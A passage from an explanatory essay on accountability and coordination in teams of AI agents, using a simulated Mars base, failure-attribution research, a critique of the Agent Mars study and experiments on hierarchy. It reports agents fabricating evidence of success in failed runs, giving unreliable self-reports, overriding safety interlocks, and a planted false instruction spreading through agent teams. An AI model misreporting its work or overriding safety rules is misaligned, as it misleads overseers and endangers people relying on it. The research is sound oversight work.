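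Wang and colleagues have a language model build such a graph. The model divides the log into subtasks and breaks each agent's work into what the agent observed, thought and did, and what result it got. It then links two steps when one used data from the other. The method works backwards from the failed subtask to separate the step that corrupted the information from those that only passed it on. It discards mistakes that were later corrected.

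Liao and colleagues measured the benefit of a similar graph. Their method identifies suspicious steps, then uses another check to pick among them. When a model chose the suspicious steps directly, the method found the right step in 19% of runs from the human-designed team and 29% of runs from the software-assembled teams. When the suspicious steps came from graphs of spreading errors and repeated loops, accuracy rose to 33% and 50%, respectively.

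Links between steps don't show whether an agent checked the information it used. The power lead's approval would have depended on the forecast even if the power lead had checked it carefully. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore audits how each agent used the information it received. One of its labels, "unverified adoption", fits step 5 exactly. In the paper's tests, adding links without this audit helped only sometimes. Adding the audit raised step accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 points.

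A model has to infer most of these links from text, and it may get them wrong. On a base, the software could record them as they arise by requiring every message to cite the entries it relies on. The router already stores which agents can contact each other, and this information is useful by itself. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a small model a description of how a team was connected doubled its score for identifying types of failure, from 0.17 to 0.35 out of 1. A much stronger model with only the log scored nearly the same, at 0.37.

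### Reading or rerunning?

Both definitions depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which no log records. Wang and colleagues, like Liao and colleagues, have a model judge this from the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that you can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it by reading a finished transcript. They want researchers to restore the system to an earlier state, change only the suspected cause, and run it again.

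Readers do seem to blame the wrong steps. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the agent only read something in 81% of the decisive steps and edited code in 6%, but the judges who read the logs placed 31% of their labels on edits. They tended to blame the step where the agent wrote down the wrong idea instead of the step where it formed the idea. In the storm, such a reader might pick the power plan at step 4, the first plainly dangerous document.

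Rerunning a task from a saved state can also mislead if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the tool failures. When they saved that position too, all the differences disappeared. The final result had been the same in every case, so comparing outcomes alone would not have revealed the problem.

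A base that wants to rerun its agents therefore has to store more than their messages. Even then, it can rerun only the software, because it can't recreate how tired the power lead was at step 5 or make them forget the outcome.

### Why not ask the agents?

The quickest way to investigate would be to ask each agent what it did and why. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents played a foraging game. Each agent chose one of nine places, and places with a richer harvest carried a higher risk from a predator. The pair went to the midpoint between their choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The study compared 800 agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

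Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the agents did so less. People who gave more weight to their partner's payoff when choosing showed less of this bias, with a correlation of −0.25. Among agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. They could therefore infer almost nothing about how much an agent had considered its partner from how it assigned responsibility. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on agents' reports of responsibility for oversight.

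The agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, much as people did, so their answers were not arbitrary. All 800 agents ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the human correlation was also weak. The study is a reason to distrust agents' accounts of their motives, but it doesn't show that their factual statements are false.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually after the run had become unrecoverable. Reports of success are therefore least trustworthy in the failed runs that investigators most need to understand.

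Even an agent with no reason to protect itself may leave out useful information. Zheng and colleagues trained simple programs to find the faulty step from a model's internal activity as it read a log. With one small model, Qwen 7B, the programs located 48% of the faulty steps in the shorter logs, while the model's own answers identified at most 14%. The programs had been trained on logs with known answers, which probably explains some of the gap.

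A separate investigating agent helps only if it is capable and has access to evidence. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, AI judges decided whether a coding task had failed because of the agent or because the task itself was defective. The best judge, which could run code and tests, agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other. Weaker judges blamed the task too often and made up plausible defences of the agent.

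The log should therefore record an agent's explanation as that agent's statement, separate from what the surrounding software observed. If the power lead at step 5 were an agent and wrote "forecast verified", the log should also show whether the agent had opened the dust readings.

### From the cause to the person who must answer

A log can often establish who is accountable while the cause is still in dispute. Experts might argue for months about steps 2, 5 and 7, but the record could still show that the power lead had authority over the load, received the dust readings and approved the plan without opening them. The power lead would then have to explain why. If the record showed instead that the readings never arrived, it could clear the power lead.

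A log can't show who was responsible for a task that was never assigned. If nobody had the job of checking forecasts, even a perfect log would show only that nobody checked them. The crew can deal with this before the storm by having the software block a power plan until its log entry names an owner and the evidence the owner used. A missing owner would then delay the plan at step 5, rather than leave the crew unable to tell who was responsible after step 9. For decisions that can't wait, the crew would have to name the owner in advance.

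Reading the log live will not reliably prevent the failure either. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model the first part of each run and asked whether the run was already lost. Its alarms were usually right, but it caught at most 29% of lost runs and gave a warning before the point of no return in fewer than 9%. It did better when it was given the task's requirements. For the storm, a better alarm would probably be a simple program that compares the battery's charge with the power needed for the longest plausible storm.

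After a failure, engineers can use the log to correct or replace the forecasting agent, but the person who put it in charge of forecasts still has to explain that choice.

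## What did the Agent Mars simulation find?

A chain of command adds delay because many messages between teams have to go through a hub. Wang used the simulated base to measure this delay and test whether approved shortcuts, a different leader or other changes would reduce it. Teams with shortcuts finished sooner in most of the situations tested. But some of the published numbers are inconsistent, and the simulation included no teams without a chain of command.

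### Thirteen scripts

A script is a written prompt that tells the agents what has happened, what they have to do, which limits apply and what they must deliver. Four of the 13 scripts are the leak, the oxygen shortfall, the dust storm and the printer shortage described earlier. In two others, the agents plan an ordinary eight-hour shift and a three-hour trip to collect rocks. The remaining seven each set a problem:

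- The power supply sags while an air scrubber strains and a spacesuit sensor misbehaves.
- Plants in the greenhouse develop leaf spots.
- A spacewalk has to cross a 20-minute radio shadow.
- The cabin-pressure controller sends out unusual network traffic at 02:17.
- Three crew members fall ill.
- A rover gets stuck on soft ground with its battery at 44%.
- Two spacecraft ask for overlapping landing slots.

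The agents respond by exchanging messages and writing a plan. Wang ran each script 20 times under each setting and reported the averages. All the agents ran on ChatGPT at temperature 0, which makes the model always choose its most likely next word. The prompt never changed, so all 20 runs of the leak script concern the same leak.

Wang varied six features: routing, leadership, handover, memory, voting and translation. Most comparisons change only one feature, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference. The paper doesn't give the version of ChatGPT or the outage rate, which determines how often operators drop out, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess both. Wang does ask later studies to report their outage rates.

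### Three kinds of failure

Wang counts a failure when:

- a machine has no controller at some point in the run, because its operator and its backup are both unavailable;
- an agent breaks a rule, for example by overriding an airlock interlock or carrying out a step that the safety officer has rejected;
- the team leaves out something it had to deliver.

The software records the three kinds of failure separately, but the published results give only their total. Since the total counts each kind equally, an average of 0.10 failures could mean that agents sometimes overrode an interlock or that they sometimes forgot the end-of-day status note.

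A fixed program checks for missing deliverables, such as required sections of the final plan, but doesn't measure the plan's quality. For example, the leak script requires a limit on how long people may stay in Ring B. A twelve-hour limit would pass this check, even though the air could run out well before then. The limit might still count as a broken safety rule, but only if the software detected that it was unsafe.

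### How the score works

The Agent Mars Performance Index, or AMPI, combines four quantities into a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Write T for the running time in seconds, M for the number of messages, F for failures and S for handovers. With Wang's default weights, the formula comes to

AMPI = 0.4 × 20/(20 + T) + 0.2 × 50/(50 + M) + 0.25 × 3/(3 + F) + 0.15 × 5/(5 + S).

Each part of the index falls as the quantity it measures rises. A run gets half the marks for time if it takes 20 seconds, and half the marks for failures if it has three. The index can also deduct marks for using shortcuts, but Wang set the weight of that deduction to zero in these experiments.

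For the science trip with shortcuts and a scientist in charge, the calculation goes like this:

| Quantity | Average | Calculation | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 29.8 s | 0.4 × 20/49.8 | 0.161 |
| Messages | 5 | 0.2 × 50/55 | 0.182 |
| Failures | 0.01 | 0.25 × 3/3.01 | 0.249 |
| Handovers | 0.1 | 0.15 × 5/5.1 | 0.147 |
| AMPI | | | 0.739 |

Wang reports 0.74, so the formula and the result agree here.

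The weights let speed offset a safety failure, a trade no crew would want its agents to make. The first failure in a run lowers the score by 0.25 × (1 − 3/4), or about 0.06. Cutting a 60-second run to 30 seconds raises it by 0.4 × (20/50 − 20/80), which is also 0.06. In the leak script, a team that overrode an airlock interlock and finished in about 14 seconds would therefore score the same as a team that obeyed every rule and took 26.

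Saving a second also raises the score far more in some scripts than in others. Shortcuts and a change of leader together saved 31 seconds on the science trip, which added 0.062 to the score. The same changes saved 40 seconds in daily operations but added only 0.006, because a run of more than three minutes has already lost most of its marks for time.

Most scripts ask for four deliverables. In those scripts, a team that stopped at once, without sending a message or delivering anything, would get 0.86 on AMPI, the index Wang uses to score teams. The highest score in the results is 0.78. AMPI also penalizes every message, including a warning that someone is still inside Ring B. Wang acknowledges that the index doesn't directly score risk or workload.

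The time in the formula is how long the computer took to finish the run, including any wait for ChatGPT's servers, so a 26-second run doesn't mean that a crew on Mars could isolate the ring in 26 seconds. Wang suggests replacing this time with the number of calls to the model, the number of decision steps or the amount of text processed. The published tables contain none of these, although the message counts give some idea of the effort.

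### Shortcuts and leaders

The main experiment combined two kinds of routing with two kinds of leadership. Strict routing closed the approved shortcuts. Either the commander always led, or the leader changed with the phase of the mission. The table gives average times in seconds for seven of the scripts.

| Script | Strict, commander leads | Strict, leader changes | Shortcuts, commander leads | Shortcuts, leader changes |
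|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | 232.4 | 220.1 | 204.3 | 191.9 |
| Emergency response | 296.2 | 294.8 | 293.7 | 292.9 |
| Science trip | 61.2 | 56.0 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
| Spacewalk in radio shadow | 58.3 | 52.9 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| Dust storm | 47.4 | 45.9 | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| Leak in Ring B | 28.7 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 25.6 |
| Illness | 23.1 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 24.9 |

The science trip improved most, from 61.2 to 29.8 seconds, or 51%. That comparison changes both routing and leadership, but the middle columns show the effect of each. Opening the shortcuts saved 26 to 30 seconds, while changing the leader saved only 2 to 5. The shortcuts suit this script unusually well because the geologists have to ask the AI group about the route and the communications group about the radio link, and there is a shortcut to each group.

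The shortcuts saved only about 1% in emergency response. Wang points out that emergency messages already go through Command and Operations, and only about 2% of them used a shortcut. The simulation therefore gives no sign that this list of shortcuts would speed up the response to a compound emergency, when a crew would most want to save time.

When the leader changed with the phase, the dust storm scenario took 50.8 seconds with shortcuts and 45.9 without. Wang suggests that extra exchanges between teams can take more time than they save when a task is already well structured. However, the agents sent seven messages either way, so the message count doesn't show any extra exchanges.

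For the leak, the full set of changes saved about three seconds. The agents sent four messages under every setting, and about a quarter of those messages used a shortcut when shortcuts were available. The shortcuts from life support and maintenance lead only to the AI group, so the time saved can't have come from life support asking maintenance directly where the hole was.

Four messages, each with one sender and one recipient, would involve at most eight of the 93 agents. Seven of the 13 scripts took seven messages or fewer. The experiment therefore mostly tests small groups from a large roster, and it provides little evidence about what happens when dozens of agents need the same hub at once.

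Wang concludes that shortcuts and changing leaders can reduce overhead "without sacrificing reliability". The average number of failures was almost the same with and without them, but failures were so rare in most scripts that a difference could easily go undetected in 20 runs. A team that completes 20 runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14% per run, with 95% confidence. A crew relying on the agents to handle a leak would need a much tighter bound.

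The strict teams also had the shared memory mentioned earlier, which lets information bypass the router. Shortcuts might have saved more time if Wang had closed that channel.

### Handover

Handover to backups gave the most consistent result, with shorter runs and fewer failures in all 13 scripts. In the emergency, average failures fell from 0.70 to 0.25 and the time fell from 338.1 to 298.6 seconds. If handover had no effect, failures would fall in all 13 scripts only about once in 8,000 experiments.

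However, this result follows partly from the definitions. Wang counts a machine without a controller as a failure, and handover exists to give such a machine a controller. The result is a useful check that the software works, but it doesn't show how well a tired technician would run the airlock after taking over partway through a spacewalk.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The average numbers of handovers per run, summed across the scripts, come to 3.85, but switching handover off added only 1.51 failures. If each handover rescued a different machine, the two figures should be close. The comparison isn't exact, because Wang counts a machine as uncontrolled only once per run, however often it loses its operator.

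The benefit barely shows in AMPI, which rises from 0.49 to 0.51 in the emergency. Avoiding failures raises the index, but the handovers that prevented them lower it.

### Memory, voting and translation

Three other modules change how the agents talk to one another. Wang tested them in teams that already had shortcuts and changing leaders. The table shows the number of scripts in which each module changed the time or the average number of failures, compared with teams without it.

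| Module | Scripts tested | Faster | Slower | Fewer failures | More failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic memory | 13 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared memory | 13 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Voting | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Translation | 13 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Without memory, an agent treats each message in isolation and may ask for information it has already received. The memory module keeps the last few turns of the conversation and a summary of earlier events. In shared mode, chosen agents can also read from a common pool.

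Basic memory was the fastest of the three settings in nine scripts, but shared memory did more to prevent failures. In the emergency, average failures stayed at 0.60 with basic memory but fell to 0.10 with shared memory, one of the larger differences in the study. Over 20 runs, that is twelve failures with basic memory and two with shared memory. However, the oxygen script took 27.1 seconds with shared memory and 21.7 with none. Wang attributes slowdowns like this to agents retrieving irrelevant material from the pool, and recommends sharing memory only where a task has many connected steps.

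Voting is meant for conflicts over resources. Agents make proposals and vote on them for up to two rounds, and a proposal needs 60% of the votes to win. If no proposal wins, the leader decides. For the spacewalk in radio shadow, the communications, operations and AI groups vote on how to divide the bandwidth. With one vote each, any two groups could outvote the third.

The extra messages usually added time, though daily operations took about eight seconds less. Failures per run rose from 0.05 to 0.30 in daily operations but fell from 0.10 to 0.01 in the emergency. Wang's written summary lists the spacewalk among the scripts that voting sped up, but in the results it slowed from 41.8 to 46.4 seconds. Even when a vote saves time, it may leave the kind of responsibility gap described earlier.

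The translator turns one group's technical terms into terms another group uses. In Wang's example, a geologist reports "hydrated silicates" and the translator tells the AI group "volatile signature". The second term is broader, since ice would also leave one. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier, agents that summarised messages left out important restrictions, and a translator could do the same.

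Translation added one or two messages to every script and slowed 11 of the 13. But Wang reports fewer failures in four scripts and a rise in AMPI from 0.52 to 0.54 for the emergency. Under the AMPI formula, a fall in handovers from 0.6 to 0.2 per run accounts for about 0.010 of that gain, which was 0.016 before rounding. In the simulation, handovers happen when operators are randomly unavailable, regardless of whether they understand each other's jargon.

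### Do the numbers agree with each other?

The handover experiment and one of the four settings in the main experiment both used strict routing with changing leaders and shared memory. This setting therefore appears twice in the results, each time as an average of 20 runs, and the two averages should be close.

| Script | Strict, main experiment (s) | Strict, handover experiment (s) | With shortcuts (s) |
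|---|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | 220.1 | 188.3 | 191.9 |
| Emergency response | 294.8 | 298.6 | 292.9 |
| Science trip | 56.0 | 34.1 | 29.8 |
| Spacewalk in radio shadow | 52.9 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Dust storm | 45.9 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Leak in Ring B | 26.8 | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| Landing slots | 33.4 | 39.6 | 32.9 |

The main and handover experiments' baseline times for the science trip differ by 21.9 seconds. In the main experiment, shortcuts saved 26.2 seconds on this trip when the leader changed with the phase. If the handover experiment's 34.1 seconds is the right baseline, the shortcuts saved only 4.3 seconds.

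The choice of baseline also changes the overall conclusion. Shortcuts made 12 of the 13 scripts faster than the baseline from the main experiment, but they made eight of the 13, including daily operations and the leak, slower than the baseline from the handover experiment. In nine scripts, the two baselines differ by more than the effect of the shortcuts, even though they use the same setting.

Slow servers could make one set of runs take longer than another, but they can't change how many messages the agents send. On the science trip, agents under strict routing sent seven messages in the main experiment but five in the handover experiment, the same number as with shortcuts. Compared with the handover result, shortcuts save no messages, and most of the time saving disappears too.

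A second problem concerns the failure rates. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a simple check for averages of whole numbers. The total of 20 whole numbers is also a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05. One failure across 20 runs gives an average of 0.05. An average of 0.01 is impossible because it would require a total of 0.2 failures.

In the main experiment, 41 of the 52 average failure rates are not multiples of 0.05. Most are 0.01. In the handover experiment, 12 of the 26 average failure rates are not multiples of 0.05.

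*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) warns that the check gives false alarms if the data aren't whole numbers or the sample size is wrong, and recommends stating this caveat with every result. Wang defines failures as counts and gives the number of runs as 20, so if both statements are correct, those averages are impossible.

An impossible average shows that there is a mistake, but not what the true value is or how the mistake arose. Brown and Heathers could apply their check to 71 published psychology articles, and about half contained at least one impossible average. They obtained the data behind nine of the articles and found a reporting error in each.

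The impossible values matter most for translation, because Wang reports exactly 0.01 failures for all 13 scripts with the translator on. The evidence that translation prevents failures therefore depends entirely on values that 20 runs can't produce. For the emergency, the closest possible result is a drop from two failures in 20 runs to none, which could easily be chance.

Some AMPI scores don't match the formula either. For daily operations with shortcuts, changing leaders and shared memory, Wang reports the same time, messages, failures and handovers throughout, but a score of 0.52 in the main experiment and 0.54 in the tests of the three modules. The formula gives 0.52. Using that value in both places removes the drop from 0.54 to 0.52 that Wang reports when the translator is on.

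In the memory results, the rows for no memory and shared memory are identical in every column for the leak, the dust storm and the printer shortage. Even the average times match to a tenth of a second, which is odd because each average should come from 20 separate runs whose length depends partly on the network.

### How much would chance explain?

Wang publishes only averages, with no error bars, ranges or standard deviations, so a reader can't tell whether a difference of two seconds is real or due to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that individual runs of a script varied with a standard deviation of ten seconds. The difference between two averages of 20 runs would then have a standard error of about three seconds, and any effect smaller than about six seconds could be chance. With the leader changing in both cases, the shortcuts changed the time by less than six seconds in ten of the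 13 scripts.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove this uncertainty. The setting fixes how a model picks each word, but the probabilities behind the choice can shift slightly with the number of other requests the server is handling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model received the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then began to diverge.

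Small differences like these can grow when an agent acts on its own earlier output. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. The share of problems an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the full test, and temperature 0 did not reliably reduce the variation. They recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected effect. Wang ran each setting 20 times, well above the single run that Bjarnason and colleagues describe as standard practice. Publishing the result of each run would show how much the runs varied and would probably settle most of the discrepancies above.

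### Which teams were missing?

Every team in the study had a chain of command, and the experiments varied only how closely the team had to follow it. The experiments were based on Wang's premise that accountable coordination is often what limits a surface mission, so they can't confirm it.

The most obvious omission from the simulation is a team whose agents may all write to each other directly. It would be evidence for Wang's view if such a team finished sooner but broke more safety rules. If it finished sooner and was just as safe, the chain of command would seem to slow teams down without making them safer. Wang loosened the hierarchy in only one way, with the list of shortcuts, and this made teams faster in most scripts with no visible loss of safety. Readers could as easily take the results as a case for loosening the hierarchy further. The comparison is feasible, since *When Does Hierarchy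 Help?* (2026), a benchmark based on industrial scheduling, treats central control, hierarchy and decentralised coordination as distinct ways to organise agents.

The study also doesn't compare its teams with a single agent, which could read the leak script and write the whole plan without sending any messages. If that agent took a hypothetical 20 seconds and delivered everything without a failure or a handover, it would score 0.80, above every team in the study. One agent may be enough for a leak that a team can handle with only four messages, at least while everyone involved can reach the same computer.

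The third omission is a conventional planning program. Wang describes two that NASA developed, ASPEN and EUROPA, and credits such systems with handling schedules and resource limits in ways that engineers can verify. The dust-storm script requires an energy budget and an order for switching things off, which suits this kind of software well. Running one on the same script would show what the language models add. Wang invites other researchers to contribute stronger classical baselines.

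None of the measurements tests accountability itself. AMPI counts seconds, messages, failures and handovers. Its closest measure of ownership is the number of machines without a controller, but a machine can have a controller even when nobody knows who ordered it to act. A direct test would be to give the logs to people who hadn't seen the runs and ask them who decided to isolate Ring B, on what evidence, and who could have stopped it. Wang could then compare how often they answered correctly under each kind of routing.

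## When does hierarchy help a team of agents, and when does it hurt?

Wang did not test teams without a chain of command. Other researchers have compared teams with and without a central agent, but their recommendations differ sharply. Differences in what the central agent does explain much of the disagreement. A central agent that checks the others' work can stop mistakes, but one that only assigns tasks may add little. A senior agent that is wrong can also mislead every agent below it.

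### Five ways to organise the same agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks, tools and computing budget to a single agent and to four kinds of small team:

- Independent agents each work alone, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Decentralised agents debate in rounds, and each can write to all the others.
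- A centralised team has an orchestrator that divides the task, and the other agents report only to it.
- A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but the agents under it can exchange some messages directly.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 configurations. The table shows the average share of tasks completed by three of the five structures.

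| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis suits a team because its parts don't depend on each other. One agent can study a company's official filings while a second reads the news and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks onto the grid and crafting the wall. Centralised teams gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already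 see the inventory. These teams used up their budget on messages.

Responding to the leak in Ring B involves both parallel and sequential work. A rover can search the outer wall while other agents study the pressure sensors inside. The steps to isolate the ring must happen in order: confirming that nobody is inside, closing the hatch, checking the seal, and rerouting the air. These results suggest splitting the search among several agents and giving the whole isolation sequence to one.

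Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse if a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the software and command-line tests. It failed on office work, where single agents completed 63% of the tasks and decentralised teams 66%. The statistical support for the rule also weakens when the analysis accounts for there being only six kinds of task. If the rule is right, it is another sign that teams help less as models improve.

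In the experiment, teams that debated as equals (decentralised) beat teams with a hub (centralised) on web research, office work and crafting, and lost narrowly on finance and software repair, so the results don't show that a hub is generally better.

### How a checking hub stops mistakes

The orchestrator in these centralised teams compares the workers' reasoning before it combines their answers. Suppose one agent reports that Ring B is losing 0.2 kilopascals a minute, and another reports a hole that would leak air ten times as fast. An orchestrator can notice that the reports conflict and ask for another measurement, whereas a team of independent agents would put both claims in the same plan.

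The benefit depends on how many mistakes the hub catches and how many it adds. If three workers each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, then without a hub at least one mistake reaches the plan with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If a hub catches half of the workers' mistakes, the probability falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. But if the hub also adds a mistake with probability h, the probability becomes 1 − (1 − h) × 0.95³. At h = 15%, the plan is as likely to contain a mistake as it was without a hub.

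Kim and colleagues sorted the errors they found into four types.

| Type of error | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent contradicts itself | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| An agent leaves out something already established | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Numerical errors build up | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Agents misunderstand each other or clash | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The hub helped most with omissions, the kind of error that would leave the technician out of a plan for Ring B. It did no better than debate on numerical errors. Teams whose agents checked each other's work, through a hub or by debate, had a factual error rate that was on average 22.7% lower than a single agent's. Such a team can still complete fewer tasks if checking uses up the budget it needs to finish.

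### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The paper gives an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. The single agent failed on more than half of the tasks, so the factor of 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

The factors estimate how much extra computing work failures of coordination cause, based on the text agents produce during a run. Kim and colleagues measure failure itself with a separate ratio:

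A = E(team) / E(single agent),

where E is the share of tasks not completed. They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaging the scores in the first table above gives 1.14 for independent teams and 1.03 for centralised ones.

The larger factors also did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other team features, such as efficiency. The independent teams were a weak comparison, because the program that joined their answers didn't take a vote. The experiment supports checking, but it gives no reason to expect a hub to make a base four times safer.

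### Letting agents choose their own jobs

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) makes the strongest case against a central coordinator. It covers about 20,810 configurations, with eight models, eight coordination methods and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison involves four of those methods.

| Method | Who chooses the roles | What agents see before they work | Score, 8 agents on GPT-4.1-mini | Score, 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
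|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One central agent | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Fixed order | Each agent | The finished work of everyone before them | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Announced intentions | Each agent | What the others say they plan to do | 0.510 | Not tested |
| Full autonomy | Each agent | Roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not tested |

In the fixed-order teams, each agent read the earlier agents' output, then either chose a role and contributed or decided it had nothing to add. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method scored 14% above the coordinator, and with two other models it scored about 12% above it. In the smaller pilot, it scored 44% above full autonomy.

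The same pilot also contains evidence for hierarchy, since the coordinator scored 27% above full autonomy. Agents that worked at the same time without seeing each other's contributions often chose the same role. Dochkina concludes that teams need a little fixed structure, and that agents should choose their roles within it.

The coordinator in this experiment was a weak hub because it assigned roles but did not check the work the other agents then did in parallel. Agents in the fixed order could read and build on finished work. The 14% may therefore reflect the benefit of seeing colleagues' work more than the harm of having a coordinator. Testing a coordinator that assigned roles to agents working in the same fixed order would separate the two effects.

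GLM-5, a weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better in the fixed order than under the coordinator, so it could evidently choose its own roles when it saw what other agents had done. In a separate test with eight agents, GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower with self-chosen roles than with fixed ones, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher. Dochkina infers that only models above some level of ability can organise themselves, but that is too broad a conclusion given GLM-5's result in the fixed order.

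All these scores come from another language model, which rated written answers to invented tasks for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practicality. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour long answers. On a base, the agents' plans would affect real equipment, and a well-written plan could still injure someone, for example by closing a hatch on them.

The fixed order is also slow, because each agent waits for the one before it to finish. If 16 agents each took 30 seconds, Ring B would lose 1.6 kilopascals before the last agent finished. A crew might use this method to plan next week's repairs and a different one for the leak.

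Dochkina did not measure accountability, and letting agents choose their own roles could make it harder to maintain. In one set of tests, eight agents used 5,006 different role names over many tasks. If a log recorded only "pressure strategist", no one could tell from it who had to answer for a decision. The method could still work if a named decision owner always acted last, as in the dance-team example.

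### When the senior agent is wrong

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when a respected member of a team makes a mistake. Five agents chose a treatment for a patient, one after another:

1. An assistant added risk scores to the patient's record.
2. A guidelines agent recommended the correct treatment.
3. A senior clinician, whom the researchers had instructed to be biased, recommended a wrong one.
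4. An auditor checked for allergies, unsafe drugs and dosing errors.
5. A final agent issued the treatment plan.

The record contained the correct recommendation in both versions. When the instructions to the last two agents did not mention the clinician's standing, none of ten runs ended with the wrong treatment. All ten did when the instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, even though they added that authorities can be wrong.

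The design made the mistake harder to stop because the auditor's job was procedural and it was instructed not to add its own clinical reasoning. A base's design could easily have the same flaw if an agent may check that the commander's order has the right format and approvals, but not whether the order makes sense.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, looked at the effect of a title alone. An agent called "General Public" discussed two pieces of writing with another agent for 12 turns, and each said which piece was better. The researchers gave the second agent one of nine titles, in three groups:

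- Judge, Foreman and Management, which suggest formal office
- Supervisor, Leader and Mentor, which the researchers link to personal respect
- Specialist, Expert and Attorney, which suggest expertise

With GPT-4o on one set of texts, the ordinary agent's agreement with the titled agent's first choice rose by 7 to 8 percentage points after a few turns when the title suggested respect or expertise, but by only 2 or 3 when it suggested formal office. Choi and colleagues report the same pattern for DeepSeek R1, but in their published figures for that model, expert titles produced the same gain as formal titles on one set of texts and a smaller gain on the other.

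Giving an agent a title also made it more likely to keep to its own view. A second experiment kept the conversation the same and changed only the second agent's label. With GPT-4o, two "General Public" agents initially agreed in 91% of cases on one set of texts. When the second agent was a "Judge", they initially agreed in 54%, and the "General Public" agent later gave way. The task had no correct answer, so giving way was not necessarily a mistake.

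These results suggest evaluating evidence separately from the sender's authority. The router on a base needs the identity of whoever gives an order, but an agent can check a pressure reading without being told that it came from the chief engineer. Airlines face a similar problem when junior crew hesitate to correct a captain, so they train crews to speak up. For software, it may be simpler to remove the sender's title before the check.

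Central agents can also defer to a majority. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a moderator had to choose how to fix an overheating phone. Seven analysts favoured slowing the processor, but three engineers had found the real cause, a software fault. The moderator first favoured the engineers' fix but ended with the wrong one in all four runs. When engineers were the majority and the moderator began with the wrong fix, it switched to the right one in three of four runs. The moderator's decision therefore depended more on the number of agents on each side than on the quality of their evidence.

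### When the error starts at the centre

A mistaken hub can spread its error quickly. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed a false notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of the six widely used agent-team frameworks they tested, every agent eventually adopted the false claim, even in some teams with a reviewer.

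In two frameworks with a central supervisor, the researchers also varied where the error began.

| Framework | Agents affected when the error began with the supervisor | Agents affected when it began with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The supervisor usually stopped a worker's error from spreading, but its own errors always spread. A false claim in an agent's instructions is probably harder to correct than an ordinary mistake, because the agent has good reason to trust its instructions. On a base, the closest equivalent might be an outdated emergency procedure in the orchestrator's memory.

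Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula from the study of contagion. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false belief in round t. Then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

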